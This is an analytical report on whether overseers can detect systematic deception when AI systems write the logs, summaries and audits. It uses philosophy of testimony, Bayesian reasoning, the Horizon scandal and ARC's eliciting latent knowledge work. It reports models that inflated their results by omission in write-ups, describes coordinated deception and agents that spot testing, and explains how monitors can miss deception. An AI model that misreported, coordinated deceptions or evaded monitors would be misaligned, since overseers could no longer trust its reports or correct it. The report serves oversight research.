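# Can overseers detect systematic deception when nearly all their evidence passes through AI?

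## How oversight comes to depend on AI reports

In AI safety, oversight is the ability to detect unwanted behaviour or properties in an AI system. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, uses the word this way. Oversight includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it trains or works, and investigating after something has gone wrong. An overseer is a person or body responsible for knowing what an AI system did and for acting on it, such as an AI company's safety team, a government institute or an outside evaluator.

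Overseers usually learn what a system does from logs, test results, summaries and incident reports, and seldom watch it at work. People used to write most of these documents, and simple programs generated the rest. AI systems now write a growing share, and an overseer who doubts one AI-written document can often compare it only with another. Could an overseer in that position discover that the reports were systematically false? Which checks would have to be beyond the AI's influence? Philosophers studied similar questions long before language models existed, because people have always had to rely on speakers, experts and instruments that they could not fully check.

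In this report, *AI channel* means any route by which evidence reaches the overseer only after an AI system has produced, selected, summarised or judged it.

### How the evidence moved

The work itself moved to AI first. AI agents are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and writing software was among the first jobs they took over. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI, reported that the vast majority of people Clark met at the leading labs and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI systems. Increasingly, they also had AI write the tests and check the code. A test is supposed to catch the coder's mistakes, but when one system writes both the code and the test, the same misunderstanding can end up in both and let faulty code pass.

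Research can also come to depend on AI reports at every stage. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, run by 35 human laboratories, shared a server for their papers, wrote 936 studies with code and data, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. The human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. The agents also kept the ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The organisers released the whole archive so that outsiders could rerun the code, but rerunning 936 studies would take a lot of work.

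Overseers rely on AI to check AI's work mainly because there is too much of it for people to check. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, note that nobody can check thousands of AI-written economics papers by hand, so AI must verify them too. In early 2025 the best AI verifiers found about 30% of the errors in their benchmark. In July 2026 one model found 99% of the errors in papers that contained only one. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, expect the same shift in the oversight of agents, whose logs are far longer than people can read. After one incident, investigators from the evaluator METR were left with more than a thousand long transcripts.

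There is a good case for AI checkers because they are cheap to run, can work without breaks, and now miss very few errors on some tasks. But a figure like 99% measures how well a checker finds catalogued kinds of errors, so we can't infer from it how well the same checker would do against a writer that had shaped its paper to get past it.

AI can also influence decisions that formally stay with people. For *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical analysis with its coding agent. The researchers had randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. A person's sign-off on a decision is therefore weak evidence that they made it independently.

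Outside evaluators have even less direct access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Readers of the public version have to take METR's word for what that evidence showed. Although these limits come from a company and not an AI system, they matter here because outsiders who can't check the company's account inherit any distortion introduced when the evidence passed through AI.

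### A company that measures its model with its model

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much Claude was helping to build its own successors. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of agents, and the use of computing power. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the company offered the measurements to support that plan. Governments might one day act on such figures.

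Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures reported by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned each a level of automation, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

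Claude is the subject of the measurement, the investigator and the judge. This doesn't suggest that the 26% figure is wrong, but a bias shared by Claude models could go undetected. If they all tend to overrate the AI's part in joint work, or to underrate it, the investigator's findings would reflect that bias and the judge would miss it. Using a separate model guards against some errors, such as a misreading in a single run, but does little against a bias that both models got from the same training. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators, who would monitor these metrics with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

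The oversight figures in the same release show how little of the agents' work people now review. Agents at the company made more than a billion decisions in August. According to IT之家, a monitoring system that reviews finished work flags around 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the 50 or so it ranks highest to human reviewers. People therefore see roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, and this selection is helpful only if the system's ranking is sound.

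### Write-ups that overstated their results

The research group Epoch AI described a case in which AI reports were misleading and people found out. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, recount a test of whether AI can invent a new method for training language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised processors to beat a strong existing method. Their results were compared with those of a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

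The write-ups gave a rosier impression. When they got stuck, both models had repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary a little between runs by chance, so anyone who repeats a run often enough and keeps the best score will seem to have made progress. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of its measures, and Sol left them out. Both models described their inventions in detail, although the inventions did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. The write-ups misled by omission, though Owen and Bye note that they "weren't directly untrue".

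Epoch's researchers caught the models because they knew what the human technique had achieved and could read the transcripts, in which both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. An overseer with only the write-ups would have had little reason for alarm. But the transcripts were also AI-written. They helped because the models reasoned more frankly than they reported, and there is no guarantee that every model will. This was not an isolated case. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers and pointed to the limits of checking only the finished manuscript.

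### Error, misreporting and deception

Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour of Sol and Fable 5 was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. An overseer needs separate terms for these possibilities because each leaves different traces.

An honest error is a false report that comes from a mistake. Isolated errors have no consistent direction. One report gives a score that is too high, the next gives one that is too low, and a log doesn't match its summary. An audit can still miss honest errors. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes how an AI reviewer at Anthropic missed the behaviour it was looking for because it accepted the mistaken reasoning of the model under review.

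Systematic misreporting means false or misleading reports that follow a pattern, whether the pattern comes from intent, training or an error that many reporters share. The Epoch write-ups fit this description, since both erred in the flattering direction. Anyone who has evidence free of the same bias can detect such a pattern by comparing the reports with it.

Deception is misreporting that serves some aim of the reporter by causing false beliefs. Whether an AI system must intend to deceive for the term to apply is disputed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite scholars who deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. They set the issue aside, arguing that what matters for safety is how such systems affect people and other agents. That is mostly the right approach for an overseer,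 but whether the reporter has an aim still matters, because a reporter with an aim may adapt when someone starts checking, which a mere bias will not do.

In coordinated deception, several reports or reporters support one false account. This is the hardest kind of deception to detect because overseers most naturally check reports by comparing them. A single false summary conflicts with an honest log, but if the log, summary and audit all fit the same false account, they agree just as an honest laboratory's documents would. Agents can coordinate in this way without conspiring. A single agent can write a log with the later summary in mind, or several copies of one model might each hide the same thing in the same way. Agents that can tell when someone is testing them would be even harder to catch.

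### The safety officer

From here on, we use the simple case of a safety officer at an AI laboratory who receives reports on 1,000 experiments a week. AI agents run and log all the experiments, summarise the logs and audit the summaries. The officer can repeat ten experiments by hand, and initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the reports are systematically false.

Philosophers would call the reports *testimony*, meaning a speaker's statements taken as a reason to believe what is said. (Those who deny that AI systems have communicative intentions may object to the word, but the officer uses the reports this way.) The officer is *epistemically dependent*, which means relying on someone else's grounds for a belief without having those grounds oneself. Such dependence is ordinary. Marchal and colleagues, drawing on a 1985 paper by the philosopher John Hardwig, point out that nobody has the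 time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. The ten repeated experiments are a different kind of evidence. If the officer picks them and runs them without the agents' help, each is an *outside check*, a way to test a report without letting the reporting AI systems determine the result.

How much one such check should change the officer's mind depends on the *likelihood ratio* of its result, which is how much more probable that result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a repeated experiment disagrees with its report 2% of the time when the reports are honest, since experiments are noisy, and 20% of the time when the reports are systematically false. The likelihood ratio of a disagreement is then 20 divided by 2, or 10.

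Now imagine 1,000 laboratories like this one. In 50 of them (5%) the reports are systematically false, and in 950 they are honest. Each officer repeats one experiment. A disagreement turns up in 10 of the 50 bad laboratories and in 19 of the 950 honest ones. Of the 29 officers who see a disagreement, 10 work in a bad laboratory, so an officer who sees one should raise the suspicion from 5% to about 34%. The same sum in odds is shorter:

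prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1:19 × 10 = 10:19

These percentages are invented, but Bayes' theorem applies whatever the numbers are. If the auditing agents would be just as likely to approve the week's reports if the reports were false, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is then no evidence either way, and the suspicion stays at 5% however thorough the audit looks.

The officer can make up for weak audits by ordering more of them only if the auditors are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the reports are honest, one auditor's verdict gives no further clue to another's. Suppose an auditor is half as likely to approve false reports as honest ones. Two conditionally independent auditors are then a quarter as likely to both approve false reports as honest ones, and ten are about a thousandth as likely to all approve. If nine of the ten auditors repeat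 the first one's conclusion, ten approvals provide only as much evidence as one.

Philosophers offer the officer four answers. Writers on testimony and expertise hold that a listener who cannot redo a speaker's work may still have good reasons to trust or distrust the speaker. Sceptics reply that a perfect deception would produce the same reports as honest agents, so studying the reports could not expose it. Reliabilists say that the officer's belief is justified if the process behind it yields mostly true beliefs, even if the officer cannot prove that it does. Coherence theorists examine how well the reports fit together, and expect a large body of lies to contain a contradiction somewhere.

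The answers differ on whether several AI systems can count as independent sources, how people have exposed sources that deceived them, and how much outside checking is enough when the officer can repeat only ten experiments in 1,000.

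## When a listener may trust a speaker or an expert

Philosophers of testimony disagree about how much a listener must know about a speaker before believing what the speaker says, but none of them thinks that people could manage without relying on what others tell them. David Hume, who set strict conditions on trusting testimony, still thought that no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful, and called it "even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether you are justified in believing a stranger in a foreign city who tells you that your hotel is three blocks down the road, when you know nothing about the stranger, good or bad.

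### Trust unless there is reason to doubt

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that we may trust speakers as we trust our eyes, until something makes us doubt them. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge among the modern defenders of this position. Burge's version, the Acceptance Principle, entitles a person to accept whatever someone intelligibly presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to, which philosophers call *defeaters*.

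*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for the Acceptance Principle. Burge argues that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only rational beings produce such statements, and that rational beings have mostly true beliefs. They can have good reasons to lie, but Burge holds that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of the speaker's interests, so a liar uses reason against one of its own functions. A listener may therefore presume that a speaker is sincere until something suggests otherwise. Graham accepts the principle but not this defence of it, because a thing can have a function and seldom perform it, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs but hardly any do.

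Burge's argument would cover any rational source, including Martians, so it would cover AI agents if they are rational in the relevant sense. Graham's objection matters more for AI agents than for people, because developers train language models partly on how people and other models rate their answers, and a false report can earn a high rating. Even if presenting the truth is a function of such a system, we can't infer that the system performs it reliably.

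On Reid's and Burge's view, the safety officer may believe the week's 1,000 reports unless a defeater turns up. A traveller who gets bad directions soon notices that there is no hotel, or meets someone who points the other way. But the officer would have to find a defeater in the logs, the summaries or the audits, and AI agents write all of these. Some defenders of default trust add that a listener must stay alert for defeaters, but an alert officer would still mostly be reading AI-written documents.

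Burge's account also implies, as Graham explains, that a listener keeps the entitlement to believe a speaker who lies systematically, as long as the listener has no reason to suspect it. An officer whom the agents had fooled completely would then be blameless. That may be right about the officer's rationality, but it doesn't help anyone detect the lies.

### Trust that a speaker has to earn

Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility*, argues that a listener may not assume, without evidence, that an arbitrary speaker is trustworthy. Philosophers trace this stricter view to Hume and call it *reductionism*, because it reduces trust in testimony to evidence from perception, memory and inference. The listener must have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Some reductionists look for evidence that people generally speak the truth,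 but Fricker requires evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion.

An example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes the demand look reasonable. You see aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English, and in it you read that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the story, but it would be odd to believe it, because you don't know whether aliens keep diaries or write fiction, or whether they mean by these words what we mean. AI agents are less strange than aliens, since they learned to write from human text, but the officer knows much less about why an agent writes what it does than about why a colleague does.

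If the officer follows Fricker, they can't use a log to establish that a summary is trustworthy, or an audit to establish that a log is. This rules out most of the evidence. Only the ten repeated experiments remain, and the officer must base any trust in the other 990 reports on inference from those ten.

Coady objects that nobody could meet such a standard. If I check what Alice says by asking Bill, and check Bill by asking Carly, I will eventually have to rely on Alice again. We obviously know a great deal from other people, so he concludes that the standard must be too high. This is a good argument about ordinary life but a weak one about the officer, because it assumes that we already have the knowledge in question. We are trying to find out whether the officer has that knowledge, and the officer may in fact know very little.

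Goldman's *Experts* (2001) suggests that ordinary listeners have more independent evidence than Coady allows. A small child who hears "cat" can usually see the cat and see that the speaker is looking at it. By the time we're adults, we have made thousands of checks like this without noticing, whereas the officer has to run an experiment for each one.

Reading the reports closely for signs of dishonesty would take less effort, but it may not justify the officer's trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists have found people are not very good at telling when a particular statement is false. Critics of reductionism use this finding to argue that listeners rarely have the positive reasons for trust that reductionism requires. One compromise position requires the listener to have only enough evidence to make trust not irrational, provided that the speaker is in fact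 reliable. The officer can meet the listener's condition but doesn't know whether the speaker is reliable.

Fricker's standard, that a listener needs grounds for trusting a speaker, seems to me the better policy for oversight, even if Reid was right that people may trust each other by default in everyday life. Default trust is safe when evidence that a speaker is wrong or lying can freely reach the listener, but it can't freely reach overseers when nearly all their evidence passes through AI.

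### Deferring to people whose reasons we can't judge

Checking can establish trust only up to a limit, which a cleverer or harder-working officer could not remove. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that a layperson often can't gather an expert's evidence, and couldn't assess it even if given it. The layperson can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and for Hardwig that is enough to make the belief rational. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to defer, because someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

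Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how often high-energy light produces a rare type of particle. The teams measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that mattered. Analysing about a third of the data took one group of 40 physicists and technicians roughly 60 person-years. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If they still count as knowing the result, people can know things without having the evidence for them, though Hardwig adds that perhaps only the group knows.

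Hardwig grants that a layperson can check one expert by asking others, but says this only lengthens the chain of reliance, which has to end with someone who has the evidence. He also allows laypeople to refuse to defer when they have grounds to think an expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such faults matter less among experts, because their peers can test the arguments and will discover the faults.

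Hardwig's case for deference relies on peers who can catch a dishonest expert. In physics there were rival groups, and a participant expected one of them to have a better technique within three years. At the officer's laboratory, the agents' peers are other agents. The officer can follow the chain from summary to log to audit without reaching anyone who has looked at the experiment, except in the ten cases where the officer has looked at it personally.

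### Goldman's five signs

Goldman thinks Hardwig is too pessimistic. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking one expert better placed than another, and Goldman examines five possible sources of such grounds. He was writing about a choice between two human experts who disagree. The officer faces the same kind of choice whenever one agent approves a report and another rejects it.

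**Arguments.** Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can't determine. A novice can still notice in a debate that one side answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which suggests, though not conclusively, that the first side has more expertise. Goldman is warier of speed and polish, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. In AI reports, polish is almost no evidence of expertise, because a language model can produce fluent answers to any objection in seconds. The officer can still check the statements that don't require expertise. If an agent reports that a result is in a certain file, or that two figures add up to a third, the officer can open the original file or do the sum.

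**Agreement.** Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence for the belief. The same may be true of agreement among copies of one model. Before giving weight to how many agents agree, the officer needs to know how they reached their verdicts, from a source other than the verdicts themselves.

**Appraisal by other experts.** Goldman counts degrees and professional licences as appraisals because other experts grant them. The equivalents for an AI agent are its test scores and the evaluations it has passed. AI systems now do much of this grading, and they have biases. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, reports an experiment that had AI models rate the strength of the same short arguments under different letterheads. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average of 0.64 out of 1 when it came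 from College Republicans, a conservative student group, and 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation. For an argument about civil rights, switching between the two names made almost no difference to the score.

An AI auditor might mark a report up or down according to which agent wrote it. Hiding the agents' names would prevent that, but Loi points out that it also discards information, because a claim's source is evidence when nobody can check the claim directly. An appraisal of an agent's reliability keeps most of its value when people have tested the agent on tasks whose answers they already knew. Even then, it covers only the agent's behaviour during the test, and some agents can tell when they are being tested.

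**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI agents draw no salary, but training can give them a bias that works like a financial interest, as with the two models in Epoch AI's test, which both described their own inventions too favourably. Goldman warns that novices have most trouble with a bias that a whole field shares, because asking a second expert won't reveal it.

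This sign remains more useful than the others because the officer can look for bias in the reports without knowing its cause. In a hypothetical case using the figures from the drug studies, the agents report that 5% of experiments turned out badly when the true figure is 38%. An officer who repeats ten experiments, picked at random, will get three or more bad results about 80% of the time. If the agents' 5% is accurate, that will happen only about 1% of the time. Exactly three bad results would have a likelihood ratio of about 22, which would raise the officer's suspicion from 5% to about 54%. A fourth would raise it to about 93%. This method works only when the bias affects many reports. An agent that falsified three important reports out of 1,000 would escape detection in ten random checks 97% of the time.

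Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best sign that a novice can trust them. The novice can judge it without already knowing the right answers, because statements that only experts can assess now can become easy for anyone to check later. For example, hardly anyone could work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and the same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working.

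An AI agent can earn a track record in this way if people see the outcomes for themselves. If other agents record the outcomes, the record is one more AI report, and using it to justify trust in AI reports would be circular. A laboratory may also replace its agents with a new model every few months, and then the old record belongs to a different speaker. Goldman allows some trust to pass from proven experts to the people they train, but that is an inference about skill. A long run of correct predictions likewise shows skill, and a skilled speaker who decides to deceive will be harder to catch.

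### Whether AI output is testimony at all

Reid, Hume and Goldman were writing about people. If AI reports aren't testimony, it might be a mistake to apply their arguments to those reports. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three common reasons for denying that a machine can testify. The first is that a machine doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. The second is that nobody can hold it responsible for what it says, so we blame the programmer when a computer gives a wrong answer. The third is that a machine can let us down but can't betray us, so we rely on it rather than trust it.

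In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey argues that listeners learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. Her best-known example is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately. The pupils come to know something their teacher doesn't believe, because the teacher's statements are reliable. This seems to let people learn from AI systems, which might make reliable statements without believing anything. But Lackey also holds that testimony comes only from persons (among whom she counts some animals), because only they have intentions, desires and motives.

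Fricker more firmly denies that machines can testify. She calls a recorded train announcement "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers may go on believing it after they learn that no one is speaking. Freiman prefers a new category, *AI-testimony*, for statements that a machine produces with no person directly involved and that strike the listener as much like a human's. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also accepts AI testimony but sees no need for a special intermediate category. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that redefining words does little to settle which AI systems to rely on. He proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human witness, while keeping track of where the comparison holds and where it fails.

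Bell's approach suits the officer best, but the dispute still matters. If AI reports aren't testimony, Burge's entitlement doesn't extend to them, and the officer should treat them like readings from an instrument, which nobody trusts before someone has calibrated it. Fricker's standard led to roughly the same conclusion. Lackey's point about words is useful whichever side is right. An overseer who had somehow established that the models in the Epoch test "knew" the truth about their scores would still have received a misleading report.

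### Whether AI advice should replace one's own judgment

If an AI system has earned trust and is right more often than its user, should the user still think the matter through? Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, hold that an authority's judgment should *pre-empt* our own, replacing our reasons rather than adding to them. They argue that if the authority is right more often than you are, you will probably be wrong whenever you overrule it.

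In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects this view for AI systems. Users may wrongly assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know. Many systems also give no usable reasons, so a doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an AI diagnosis has nothing to replace it with. Lange argues that users should treat AI output as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default, except when the question falls outside the field in which the system was validated, when there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they know something relevant that the system probably didn't consider.

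Deferring to an agent and weighing its report against other evidence lead to different conclusions only when the other evidence is stronger than the report. Suppose an agent that is right 95% of the time reports that an experiment worked, but the officer has a hunch that it didn't, and the officer's hunches are right 60% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and the officer had no view beforehand, the agent's report has a likelihood ratio of 19 and the hunch one of 1.5. The odds are still almost 13 to 1 that the experiment worked, so both methods give the same answer. If the contrary evidence is instead a repeated experiment that gives the right result 98% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 49, and the odds are about 5 to 2 that the agent is wrong. An officer who let the agent's report replace all other reasons would ignore this stronger evidence.

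Lange is right, then, at least where the user has evidence of that quality. But people may find it hard to weigh advice properly. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment were free to weigh the agent's advice, and they mostly followed it. Lange's four exceptions also run into the same difficulty as default trust. Each depends on the user learning about a bias, a disagreement or an omission, and the officer would learn about most of these from AI agents. Lange requires that an AI authority come with some means of continually checking its reliability, and thought in 2025 that few systems would qualify. AI systems have become much more capable since, but that doesn't give users a way to check their reliability.

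### The Horizon cases

British courts in effect trusted a machine by default, with bad results. From 1999 the Post Office installed Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, in its branches. Horizon began showing shortfalls that subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches as self-employed contractors, couldn't explain. The Post Office demanded that they make up the money. Between 1999 and 2015 prosecutors used Horizon's figures against more than 900 people, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the cases. Many of the accused went to prison or lost their homes.

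Horizon was faulty software, and people at the Post Office and Fujitsu, not an AI system, denied or concealed its faults. The cases are relevant because of the rule the courts followed. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This presumption is very nearly the Acceptance Principle applied to a machine.

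There were reasons to doubt Horizon, but the defendants couldn't get at them. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors and held the detailed transaction records that might have shown where a shortfall came from. Subpostmasters saw little more than the totals on their own terminals. Many who rang the helpline were told that nobody else was having trouble, which hid the evidence that would have helped them most. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called repeatedly about shortfalls totalling roughly £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and he could not afford a lawyer for the trial in December 2006. The next month the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly, and the costs bankrupted Castleton.

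Fricker's stricter standard would have put the burden on the side that held the records, but it might not have prevented this. The old requirement was a weak safeguard because in practice a prosecutor could often meet it with a signed certificate. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had recommended repealing it in 1997 because it thought the rule served no useful purpose. Requiring evidence that a machine is trustworthy achieves little if its owner can meet the requirement by producing another document.

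The truth came out after the subpostmasters found one another and 555 of them sued the Post Office. In that civil case, the Post Office had to hand over the error log, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified that Fujitsu staff could access branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

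Even with the presumption against them, the subpostmasters had one advantage over the safety officer. They had worked behind the counter and knew they hadn't taken the money, so each had some evidence that had never passed through Horizon. When AI agents run 1,000 experiments in a week and the officer repeats ten, no person has seen the other 990.

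## The sceptical view: perfect deception leaves no trace in the reports

The subpostmasters could dispute Horizon's figures because they remembered what they had done with the money. Philosophical sceptics ask what anyone could know if even memories like these might be false. In his *Meditations* of 1641, René Descartes imagined a demon that could deceive him about almost anything, including whether he had hands. In a modern version, which Rebus Community's *Skepticism* traces to the philosopher Gilbert Harman in 1973, you are a brain in a vat, and computers feed you the experiences of an ordinary life.

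Sceptics don't have to think that either story is likely. They need only the point that you couldn't tell if it were true. Comesaña and Klein (2026), who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, set out the standard argument roughly like this:

1. If I am justified in believing that I have hands, I am justified in believing that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
2. I am not justified in believing that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
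3. So I am not justified in believing that I have hands.

The first premise relies on *closure*, the principle that if you are justified in believing one thing, you are justified in believing whatever obviously follows from it. Closure applies to any degree of justification, however modest, so pointing out that knowledge doesn't require certainty doesn't answer the sceptic's argument.

The second premise needs some support, and another version of the argument gets to the same conclusion by comparing evidence:

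1. If my evidence justifies a belief, it supports that belief more than it supports any incompatible one.
2. My evidence doesn't support "I have hands" more than "I am a handless brain in a vat", because I would have the same evidence either way.
3. So my evidence doesn't justify me in believing that I have hands.

Philosophers call this the *underdetermination* argument. Its first premise is that evidence can't justify a belief unless it favours that belief over its rivals (*The Neurotic Dogma of Reality*, Blog of the APA, 2023).

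### Why more reports don't help the officer

Suppose the agents report that experiment 412 worked. The officer's equivalent of the brain in a vat is the possibility that the experiment failed and the agents faked the report. By closure, an officer who is justified in believing the report must also be justified in rejecting that possibility, and nearly all the evidence about it consists of more reports.

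The underdetermination argument has an exact counterpart in the officer's arithmetic. A perfect deceiver produces any given set of reports with the same probability as an honest system would. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the officer's odds stay where they started:

1:19 × 1 × 1 × 1 × … = 1:19

The suspicion starts at 5% and is still 5% after a week's 1,000 reports and a year's 52,000. Of the 1,000 imaginary laboratories, the 50 with deceptive agents hold the same kinds of files as the 950 with honest ones, so even a brilliant statistician could not tell from the files which laboratories have deceptive agents.

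Matching an honest system's reports exactly is harder than it sounds. Even in an honest system, some experiments fail, some logs contain mistakes, and auditors complain about both. A perfect deceiver would have to include these problems at the usual rates, because a year of spotless reports would itself be suspicious.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the reports should neither raise nor lower the officer's confidence that the agents are honest, but the officer can still learn about the experiments from them. If an officer is 95% confident in the agents and they report that experiment 412 worked, the officer can conclude that it probably did. That 95% has to come from something other than the reports, such as knowledge of how developers trained the agents or how similar agents behaved when people could check them. The sceptic has shown that the agents could be lying undetected, but this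 isn't evidence that they are lying.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI version of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery, and the owners see only what a camera shows. The system predicts the camera's images for each plan it considers, then carries out the plan whose predicted images look best by the owners' judgment.

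Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the images look the same, the owners will rate the plans equally. The AI doesn't need to want to deceive them, since a search for plans that produce good-looking images can find the bad one.

The owners have one advantage over Descartes, because the system must in some sense represent tampering with a camera to predict what the camera will show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues asked for a way to train the system to report what it knows, so that when the owners ask whether the diamond is still there, it answers "no" if it isn't. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, whatever the system had learned, and need only a little more computing power than training without it.

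Christiano and colleagues explain why the natural approach, training the system on easy questions where people are sure of the answers, might not keep it honest on hard ones. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which puts what the system knows into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. Both give the same answers on the easy questions, so both get the same score. In the officer's terms, the training data have a likelihood ratio of 1. If the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake.

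Their report then proposes a fix for the method and describes how the fix could fail. Suppose a person operates the vault, deliberately fools the other people watching, and supplies the true answers. A simulator of an ordinary viewer would now get some questions wrong, but a simulator of a very careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would not. Even that simulator would miss tampering that depended on physics no human understood. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the system might learn things faster than the assistants could explain them.

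Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to have many independent sensors but didn't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might defeat them all. Owners who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard are also already in a dangerous position. These are good reasons for researchers to look for something better, but weaker reasons for an overseer to do without the sensors, because an overseer has to deal with the agents the laboratory has now rather than the worst case.

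### Where the work stands

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but the problem remains unsolved. Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* then proposed looking at the mechanism behind a prediction. If the model normally predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond is there, predicting the same image for a different reason might be a sign of tampering. By 2026 this was mostly "on the back burner", according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, whose author couldn't say how the approach would work.

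ARC now tries to estimate from a model's inner workings how often the model will do something catastrophic. Its researchers refuse to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen, because training rewards the model for looking good to us. They are willing to generalise from samples about the rest of the world, which hasn't been shaped by such a process. Christiano, who has returned to run ARC, estimates in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

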